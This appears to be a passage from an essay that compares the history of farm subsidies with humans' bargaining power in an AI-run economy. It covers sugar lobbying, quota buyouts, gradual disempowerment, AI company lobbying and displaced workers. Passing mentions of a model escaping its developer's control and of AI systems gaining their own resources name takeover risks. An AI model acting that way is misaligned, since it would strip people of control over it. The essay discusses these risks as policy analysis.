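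A group that already exists can also oppose a farm program with very little extra effort. The League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress on environmental votes, included the 1996 sugar vote in its ratings because cane growing in Florida disrupted and polluted the Everglades. Heritage Action, a conservative group, scored a 2013 vote (*KEY VOTE*, 2013). This resembles Olson's by-product theory, except that the lobbying is a by-product of other campaigns. Sugar is only one of many issues for these groups, which limits what they will do about it.

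Heritage Action pointed out that the 2013 sugar amendment would have saved $82 million over ten years. That is less than 3 cents per American a year, because buyers, not taxpayers, bear most of the sugar program's cost. Direct payments are a much better target for a taxpayer group. The House voted 230 to 194 for lower limits on payments to individual farmers on the same day it rejected sugar reform, according to The Hagstrom Report's *House rejects sugar amendment; approves payment limits* (2013). This fits the view that hidden support is safer than open support, although negotiators loosened the limits before the bill became law.

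Free-market arguments seem to have had some influence on Republicans. Most members of both parties voted against sugar reform in 2018, but 42 percent of the Republicans who voted supported it, compared with 22 percent of Democrats. These percentages are based on party counts from the Cato Institute.

Environmental groups also make deals with farmers. In 2013, farm and conservation groups promised not to support amendments that might weaken crop insurance or the rules requiring subsidized farmers to protect wetlands and fragile soil. They then urged the House not to back cuts in insurance subsidies for high-income farmers, according to The Hagstrom Report's *House rejects sugar resolution, Democratic instruction, approves Ryan crop insurance resolution* (2013). The House backed the cuts anyway, but the final law left them out and extended the conservation rules to crop insurance. The conservation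 groups had good reason to defend insurance subsidies because farmers who received them would now have to follow the rules.

### The end of peanut and tobacco quotas

Opponents of the peanut and tobacco quotas succeeded, and in both cases the government compensated the people who owned the quotas.

Peanut butter and candy makers had long complained about the price of American peanuts, and trade agreements in the 1990s began to let in more foreign ones. In 2002 Congress abolished peanut quotas and paid their owners 11 cents a pound each year for five years, about $1.3 billion in all. It also gave peanut growers the same kinds of payments as grain and cotton growers. The reform was as much a change in the form of support as a defeat for the growers.

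Tobacco farmers gave up more when a 2004 law ended their quotas and price supports without replacing them. By then, cigarette companies were buying more of their tobacco abroad, and the government had cut the main quotas by about half since 1997. For each pound of quota, owners received $7 and growers $3, spread over ten years. The government raised the total, about $9.6 billion, through a levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers. Because the levy was compulsory, no company could benefit from cheaper tobacco while leaving the others to pay for the buyout.

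The owners of tobacco quotas were often not farmers. Gardner cites estimates that tobacco farmers owned only 24 percent of the quota for flue-cured tobacco, a major cigarette type, in 1981. The rest belonged to people such as retired farmers and their heirs. In 1984 the right to sell a pound rented for about 45 cents a year in North Carolina. If ending the quotas lowered the price of tobacco by 40 cents a pound, a grower who had been renting would gain 5 cents, while the owner would lose all 45. Supporters of the buyout therefore had to win over the owners more than the farmers.

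The $7 a pound that quota owners received was generous. In 1984 quota sold for $1.35 to $1.80 a pound, only three to five times its annual rent, because buyers expected the program to weaken. The $7 payment was more than 15 times the 1984 rent, although rents may have risen by 2004.

### Is compensation the better explanation?

Cigarette companies and candy makers are both well organized, but only the cigarette companies got rid of the program that raised their costs. This difference fits an explanation based on compensation better than one based on the size of the opposing groups. However, the tobacco quotas were already shrinking, so their owners had good reason to sell. Sugar growers have a program that works well for them, and would probably ask for more compensation to give it up.

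Users could still afford a sugar buyout on favorable terms, because GAO estimates that they lose more each year than growers gain. If growers accepted a payment equal to four years of their gains, users would recover the cost in two to three years. A payment equal to 15 years of gains would take roughly 8 to 12 years to recover. But growers would have to agree, and Congress would have to tax a very wide range of food companies or find the money elsewhere.

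Opponents have sometimes defeated farm programs without farmers being compensated. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the House voted 215 to 178 that year against phasing out support for honey, even though the Senate had voted to end it. Congress cut off the subsidies a few years later and repealed the program in 1996. It also phased out support for wool and mohair. Under both Olson's and Becker's theories, we would have expected the honey program to survive, because beekeepers are a tiny group and supporting them cost each taxpayer almost nothing.

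In 2002, Congress restored support for honey, wool and mohair, but the peanut and tobacco quotas have never returned. Compensation may therefore matter most for making a cut last. Once the owners had sold their quotas, they had no reason to lobby for them, while beekeepers could still gain from renewed support. Five programs are too few to settle this, especially since peanut growers received new support and tobacco was becoming less popular.

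It can also be easier to deny an interest group something new than to take away what it has. In April 2026 the House voted 280 to 142 to remove a farm bill provision that would have overridden state and local rules on pesticide warnings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Farm Bill Pesticide Language Stripped by House in Amendment Vote* (2026). The pesticide industry is well organized, but it received no compensation for losing the provision.

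### Can Congress cut farm support?

Sheingate credits the opponents with more power. Many political scientists thought the division of power in Congress helped farm groups control policy, because they had to win over only a few committees. Sheingate argues that it also gave consumer advocates, environmentalists and budget cutters many places to exert influence. Redistricting reduced the number of rural seats, and budget rules introduced after 1974 forced the agriculture committees to work within spending limits. The 1996 switch to fixed payments followed two decades of such pressure.

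Later spending weakens the claim that this was a successful cut. Congress brought back price-linked payments in 2002 and added about $66 billion for farming in the 2025 law, according to Barston. Miller reports in *House passes $95B measure with ag aid, Senate outlook is shaky* that the House passed a budget resolution in July 2026 with up to $12 billion more in farm aid, though its prospects in the Senate were uncertain. Budget rules restrain emergency aid much less than regular programs, and a Congress that listens to critics of farm support also listens to farmers when prices fall.

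The 1996 reform ended the requirement that grain and cotton farmers idle land each year in return for support, and Congress has not restored it, although the payments came back. Hardly any group with a lobby wanted the requirement back. Feed buyers, grain traders and farm suppliers had all lost business when land stood idle, and many farmers disliked the restrictions too.

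## What bargaining power people would keep in an AI-run economy

Farmers won support from governments that still relied on other people's work, taxes and military service. In an AI-run economy, almost everyone could lose economic importance at the same time. Writers on AI disagree about whether governments would then keep serving the public.

### Governments that no longer need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people influence governments deliberately, by voting and protesting, and also without trying, because the state needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This gives the state reason to educate people and to avoid driving them to revolt. If AI systems do the work and generate the tax revenue, that reason weakens. If AI systems also take over policing and the army, the government no longer has to worry that its soldiers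 will refuse to fire on a crowd.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government, which could happen without any AI system seizing power. People might stay rich while deciding less and less, or they might eventually struggle to afford land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment would be permanent only if people also lost any realistic way of regaining their influence, which more automation alone does not show. Generous transfers therefore wouldn't rule out permanent disempowerment, because people could receive them and have no say in whether they continue.

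The argument assumes that historically, states treated people well because they needed them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." But serfs and slaves were needed and still treated badly, and Ghana's government paid cocoa growers almost nothing for a crop it relied on for revenue.

A more defensible version is that being needed helps people who can impose consequences on those who ignore them. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* takes this view of how economic development strengthened citizens, but acknowledges that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted. If several causes mattered, losing one might weaken democracy without ending it.

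### What oil states do with their money

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) define the curse as the loss of any incentive to invest in people once AI provides the income. They compare it to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. A government funded by oil gains little from building schools, because it doesn't need a skilled population to tax.

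They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. But their own examples show that a government's sources of revenue are a poor guide to how its people fare. The Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil. Nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, and Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

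Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Alaska also fits this pattern. It has no state income tax, and it has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, though the governor cut the payment roughly in half in 2016 after oil revenue fell.

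Some dictatorships share their oil wealth too. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year in 1995–2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

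Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats against the ruler. When an organized mass movement tries to take over the central government, rulers with oil money can afford both soldiers and schools, and they use the schools to draw support away from the rebels. In a global comparison, secondary school enrollment over the 15 years after such a threat began was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that faced one than in those that didn't. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil.

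Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from the intelligence curse. A ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once the fear is gone, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. They point out that weapons have changed the balance of power before. Bronze was so scarce that a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield, but iron was common enough to arm large infantries, and power spread more widely. Their objection that rulers can stop sharing is the weaker of the two. Oman kept improving for decades after the rebellion of the 1960s and 1970s, and Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programs to last because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. The objection about surveillance and drones is harder to answer from the history of oil states, since none has had an army that could do without people.

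The Gulf states also fit poorly with the claim that benefits go to the people whose work a state needs. In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, but citizens receive most of the benefits. The citizens are cheap to support because there are few of them, and their rulers want their loyalty.

### Votes, law and a larger economy

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Retired people, for example, produce little for the market, but the United States spends more than $1.5 trillion a year on Social Security, and politicians are afraid to cut it. Retirees are in a safer position than displaced workers would be, because they paid into the system and younger voters expect to retire themselves.

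In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form for companies that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. In response to concerns about gradual disempowerment, they argue that humans would still have the vote and could use it to regulate these companies and redistribute their profits.

Economic growth would make redistribution much easier. Paying every American $20,000 a year would cost about $6.8 trillion, more than a fifth of current output. If the economy became ten times larger, the same payments would take about 2 percent of output. They would be cheap because there would be so much more to tax, not because the recipients were a small group, as in Becker's argument. But the owners of AI companies would have a lot of money at stake and could lobby against the payments.

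In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) doubts that the wealthy would agree to even a cheap transfer. Carvalho argues that rich countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions, and that elites who no longer depended on workers would have no incentive to support a universal income. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind its rivals. But if elections still decided policy, a transfer would not need the agreement of the wealthy.

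That condition may not hold, even if nobody abolishes elections. In the model in *Polarization by Design* (2025), elites need majority approval for their policies and can pay to change what voters want. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite moves society toward an even split more quickly, because an even split leaves fewer people to persuade the next time it wants a different policy. Competing elites may prefer a more united public, which is harder for a rival to win over. Votes still bind the elites in this model, but voters could lose their independence.

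Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people who live on government payments instead of paying taxes would lose some leverage over the government and give it leverage over them. A universal income could therefore solve the economic problem while leaving people with less political power.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. For example, $1 of model use might carry a 10-cent tax, paid to the country where the customer is using the model. An early law would not bind later governments, which is the problem farmers face in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. It could still help, because people defend payments they already receive more strongly than they demand new ones.

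### Wages without a share of the economy

People might also continue to earn wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power. Some work, likely including energy production, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as live performance, is supplementary, and growth can continue without more of it. As computing power becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people.

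Compute remains limited at any given time, so a person who does a job frees some of it for another use. If replacing a nurse would take $50,000 worth of compute a year, a hospital will pay a nurse up to $50,000 but no more. In the simplest case, where the economy has automated every kind of work,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*) and total wages = *A* × *H*,

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the amount that would be needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the value of one unit of compute. The share of output that goes to wages is therefore *H* / (*Q* + *H*). It approaches zero as *Q* grows, although wages themselves don't fall.

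The table shows this for *A* = 1 and *H* = 100. The last column assumes that workers have no income besides their wages.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Wages as a share of output | Tax on compute income that would double workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 11% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

Both sides of the dispute can use these figures. Doubling everyone's income requires almost no sacrifice as the economy grows. But a general strike would cut output by half in the first row and by only 1 percent in the last, so workers would have lost nearly all the power that comes from refusing to work. Restrepo similarly argues that if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse today, but the model's economy would hardly be affected.

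Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI could do all work. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a separate economy without AI and producing what they used to. But some workers could still lose a great deal, especially when AI takes over the last task that made their skills scarce.

The result also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. A separate economy would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources too. But that total could rise without helping people who rent. Farmers who owned their land would do well in such an economy, while farm workers might not.

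### Owning capital without controlling it

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, income would go to the owners of capital and inequality would keep growing. In the past, a rich family that kept buying hammers would run short of workers to use them, so each new hammer earned less and wages rose. Machines that can operate without workers would remove this limit.

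Trammell and Patel see a global progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that the debate conflates several questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ultimately pays a tax.

Broad ownership of shares would let more people live on profits, but they would need to buy the shares while they still had wages to save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy that relies partly on workers' savings to finance investment. As automation erodes wages, those savings become less useful, and under certain conditions the economy stops relying on them. Workers, unlike people who were already rich, would then have lost influence as investors as well as employees.

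Owners can also lose influence while their wealth grows. Suppose people's investments grow by 8 percent a year in an economy that grows by 10 percent, because the extra growth goes to founders of new companies or to AI systems with their own resources. After 50 years, people would have about 47 times as much wealth, but their share of the economy would have fallen by 60 percent.

Duvenaud compares this to the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections at the start of the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods, since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. Duvenaud concedes that an AI-run economy might respect people's property and that keeping people alive would be very cheap. The danger would come later, if land or energy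 became scarce and people's use of it began to look wasteful.

Human ownership may mean little if owners can't follow what their companies do. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an owner would keep a legal right to the profits but give an AI manager a digital certificate to sign contracts and spend money. The manager could pass limited powers on to other AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One relevant assumption is that courts would keep enforcing the right to profits for owners who could do little if the courts stopped.

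### Where farmers fit

The history of farm support shows that governments sometimes help people whose work they do not need. The United States has paid farmers to leave land idle, while poor countries taxed farmers who produced much of their national income.

Kulveit and colleagues make the broader claim that governments respond to people because they depend on the population as a whole. Farm support can't test this, because as farming shrank, governments needed fewer farmers but still depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers, judges and officials.

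Governments also still needed food. Farming is a small part of a rich economy but a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, because everybody has to eat. Farmers' own strikes failed, so their leverage came mostly from governments' fear of shortages, as in Britain in the 1940s. People in a fully automated economy would have no product that others feared losing.

Farmers' experience supports the view that votes can matter more than output. In African countries where parties competed for votes, rural majorities gained an advantage they lacked elsewhere. People displaced by AI would also be a majority, which should make them stronger at the polls than farmers in rich countries. But those farmers used elections and courts that the rest of society also needed, so they never had to keep democracy going by themselves.

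Property rights protected the owners of tobacco quotas well, even those who no longer farmed. Most American farm families also had other income, so losing a subsidy would seldom have ruined them. A person who lived entirely on a universal income would have much more to fear if the government threatened to stop it.

The history of farm support is also some evidence that competition between countries need not force governments to abandon costly transfers. Japan and South Korea became rich while giving their farmers some of the heaviest support in the world. But farm support was a small expense for them, and most of their rich competitors subsidized farmers too. A country supporting its whole population might face rivals that supported hardly anyone.

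## Whether displaced people could organize as farmers did

The number of farmers fell as farming became a small part of the economy, but in an AI-run economy people could become a small part of the economy while still numbering more than 8 billion. Neither Olson nor Becker wrote about such an economy, so applying their theories to it requires inference. By Olson's reasoning, 8 billion people would be a latent group, while the few companies that owned the leading AI systems would find it much easier to act together.

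World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose governments paid out that amount in equal shares, about $14,500 a person, and ten AI companies each paid a tenth of the tax. A 1 percent cut in the payments would save each company $120 billion a year and cost each person $145. Any one of the companies would gain from paying for the whole campaign for the cut, as long as it cost less than $120 billion. A person who gave $145 to the campaign against the cut would make no noticeable difference.

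People would have more reason to fight over the whole payment, as in Levine's farm example, because it could be most of their income. Companies might therefore do better to ask for many small cuts than for one large one. Fifty annual cuts of 1 percent would reduce the payment to about $8,800.

### AI companies as the small group

AI companies are already spending more on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s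 Influence Operation* (2026).

The lobbying budgets are small for companies with so much at stake. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend about $30 million a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. The companies may expect little return from spending more. Or each may be leaving part of the cost to the others, which would fit Olson's argument that even small groups usually spend too little on lobbying.

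The companies also disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), wants light rules and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. A tax on all AI companies would probably unite them more than safety rules do, because they would all have to pay it.

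Yet some of them have proposed such taxes. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, describes policy papers in which OpenAI suggested a robot tax and a public wealth fund, and Anthropic suggested taxes on computing power. A company has less to fear from a tax that its rivals also pay, as with the levy that funded the tobacco buyout. Free Systems doubts that these offers will settle anything, because social contracts usually come from organized pressure. Its main example is the New Deal, which Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed amid strikes and mass movements. The farm law of 1933 fits this pattern only partly, because the main farm lobby was weak at the time.

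Political money did not reliably win elections in November. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). But most of the money came from the crypto industry, and Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Democrats won control of Congress, so some of the Republicans the networks backed might have lost anyway. The results also don't measure any influence over legislators who change their positions to avoid becoming a target.

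### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

A company can also draft the law it wants. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

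Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and described it as a victory for business interests over safety. Hashim also argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. By October 20 Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

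The bill concerned dangerous models, so it is weak evidence of how AI companies would lobby over transfers, but it does show how easily one company can put detailed legal text in front of legislators. The critics had no mass membership either, yet a few specialists who read bills closely were enough to get a promise of changes, at least from a company that cares about its reputation for safety.

### A lower tax rate, but the same bill

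A universal income in an AI-run economy could reverse the numbers in Becker's argument, with billions of recipients and far fewer payers. Suppose 80 million people, about 1 percent of the world's population, own everything and pay for the $120 trillion transfer.

| Size of the world economy | Tax rate | Tax per owner | Owner's income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100% | $1.5 million | $0 |
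| 10 times larger | 10% | $1.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 100 times larger | 1% | $1.5 million | $148.5 million |

Each owner's bill stays at $1.5 million however large the economy becomes. Whether owners resist less as they get richer depends on how they resist. In the politician-voter example, people's opposition depended on their loss divided by their remaining income, so it would fall by about nine-tenths between the last two rows. In Becker's model, however, a dollar of tax counts the same even for an owner with an income of $150 million, so these owners could lobby as hard as before and would have much more money to do it with.

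The lower rate should still reduce deadweight cost, which is the part of Becker's theory that carries over best. How much it helps depends on the tax. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites a study by researchers at the International Monetary Fund, which found that a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain cost households more than twice as much income as it raised. At that ratio, the $120 trillion transfer would cost more than $240 trillion. That is a fifth of output in an economy ten times today's size and a fiftieth in one a hundred times as large. The ratio would probably be lower, because the necessary tax rates are below 15 percent and deadweight cost tends to rise faster than the tax rate.

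Governments would also have to find new sources of money. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. If jobs disappeared, governments would lose that revenue just as more people needed support. The obvious replacement is a tax on capital, but companies can move capital abroad.

Most of the world's people would have no vote in the countries best placed to tax the leading AI companies, probably the United States and China. Brazil's cotton growers did get money from American taxpayers, but only after Brazil won a trade case and threatened American exporters. A country whose people had lost their incomes might be unable to make a similar threat, because exporters would have little to lose in its market.

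AI companies might have a stronger threat. Carvalho imagines a few of them becoming so important that denying a country access to their critical software would be equivalent to a national strike. A handful of companies would find it much easier to hold a strike together than farmers did, although a government might respond by seizing their data centers.

### Jobs that nobody lost

A single displaced profession would resemble farmers more than humanity as a whole does. Its members would have similar skills and might want the same policy, and everybody else could share the cost of helping them. But displaced groups could still be large. *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs. That is well above the peak number of American farms,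 and the workers are in fields as different as office support, retail and trucking.

Displaced people also have less reason than farmers to stay in the group. A dairy farmer owns land and a milking parlor that would lose value if support ended, whereas a clerk who retrains as a nurse no longer gains from anything that protects clerks. Ramírez and colleagues expect only about one in seven of these workers to be able to move with little or no retraining, which means many would remain. But anyone who put time into a campaign might have left the occupation before it succeeded.

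People may not know that they are among the displaced. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers attributed the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs. AI might be responsible, but so might higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

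If 300 graduates apply for 100 jobs and AI reduces the number of jobs to 80, employers reject 220 applicants instead of 200. Twenty of the 220 would have been hired without AI, but nobody can tell which 20, and each rejected applicant has only about a 9 percent chance of being one of them. Wheat growers in 1932 could all tell they had been harmed, because they could see the price of wheat.

Surveys suggest that few people think they have lost out to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, of 1,250 American workers in July and August. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The question about losing a job did not cover people who never got one. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62 percent expected AI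 to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on their own job.

Unemployment may change how people vote even if nobody organizes. Free Systems cites work by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. A parent whose child can't find a first job might then vote differently without joining a group. A guess published in Free Systems is that a serious backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, at most 1 percent of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue.

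Anger about data centers has moved faster. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. But data centers are a local cause, and people can stop one by voting no. Agreeing on how to share the profits from AI is harder. Free Systems reports that Americans in both parties support regulating AI when pollsters ask broad questions, but Democrats are much more willing than Republicans to intervene in the economy when the questions are about specific measures.

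### Cheaper organizing and outside money

AI agents could make organizing much cheaper by finding people with the same problem, answering their questions and collecting pledges that come due only when enough others have signed. If this cut the cost of organizing each member from $50 to $1, the total for 11 million displaced workers would fall from $550 million to $11 million. Ten AI companies would save almost nothing, because their leaders can already meet easily. In Levine and Modica's model, an equal fall in the cost per person therefore helps the larger group more.

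It would not end free riding, though, and companies could also use AI to send legislators millions of letters from people who didn't exist. Once legislators could no longer tell which letters were real, an honest campaign by displaced workers would influence them less, and they might give more weight to a personal meeting with a lobbyist.

Like the Farm Bureau, an organization of displaced people would need something to sell, and AI might make advice and other services so cheap that selling them would not fund lobbying. Deducting dues from a universal income would work better. A dollar a year from each of 8.3 billion people would raise more than 250 times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia now spend on federal lobbying. But governments would have to agree to collect the dues, and they could forbid the organization to spend them on lobbying, as Congress did with the beef checkoff.

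Outside money helped start the Farm Bureau, and companies are now funding help for displaced workers. RAISE US works with states and employers on training and the safety net. It has commitments of more than $735 million, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026). *AI is plowing through the workplace* (ABC News, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners. The head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, sits on the group's advisory board.

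So far RAISE US is a project for workers rather than an association of them. It might produce a lobby if states required local workers to form an association before they could get help, as many states required of farmers who wanted a county agent. The railroad that helped pay for an early farm adviser wanted more productive customers and had little to fear from them. AI companies would have less reason to fund an organization that might ask Congress to tax them.

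### Rules that require human workers

Displaced workers might also ask for rules that reserve some work for people. Dorrell describes how American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Dockworkers who struck the following year won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks that they wanted. Both groups already had unions, and their employers still needed them. Workers whom AI has already replaced can't strike, so they would need a law, such as the ban on self-driving cars and trucks that Senator Josh Hawley has called for.

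Such rules resemble price supports, which help farmers only if they keep farming. Suppose software can drive a truck for $10,000 a year, but the law requires a human driver who earns $60,000. For the same total cost, the shipper could buy the software and pay the driver $50,000 to stay home. A driver who valued the free time at more than $10,000 a year would be better off.

The driver might still prefer the rule, because a later government could easily stop the cash, while shoppers would hardly notice what the rule added to prices. The rule would also keep drivers numerous, with a union and votes. Acemoglu and Robinson give the same reason for farmers to prefer wasteful subsidies. Drivers could also defend the rule on safety grounds, sometimes perhaps correctly.

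But a rule like this could become much more expensive than price supports did. If the law required a person to approve every loan, an economy with 100 times as many loans would need 100 times as many approvals. People would become a bottleneck, which would give them bargaining power but also hold back everybody else. The rule would be hard to keep if borrowers could get loans in another country. Dockworkers are safer in this respect than screenwriters because ports can't move abroad.

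Protection for existing workers may also do little for the people missing from the white-collar figures. An employer that can't replace its staff may hire fewer people. As with tobacco quotas, the benefits would go mainly to those already in the field when the rule began.

The government could slow automation without banning it by changing taxes. Dorrell cites Acemoglu's estimate that taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of an American worker but only 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment. At those rates, a worker paid $60,000 costs $75,000, so an employer would save money by buying a machine priced at up to about $71,000 instead, even if the machine costs more than the worker before tax. Equal tax rates would remove this incentive, but would protect jobs only where workers were cheaper than machines before tax.

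Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services than rely on cash payments. This would waste less than requiring drivers in self-driving trucks, as long as people still wanted human carers and teachers. A budget for care workers would be as visible and as easy to cut as a cash payment, but the families who depended on the care would have their own reason to defend it.
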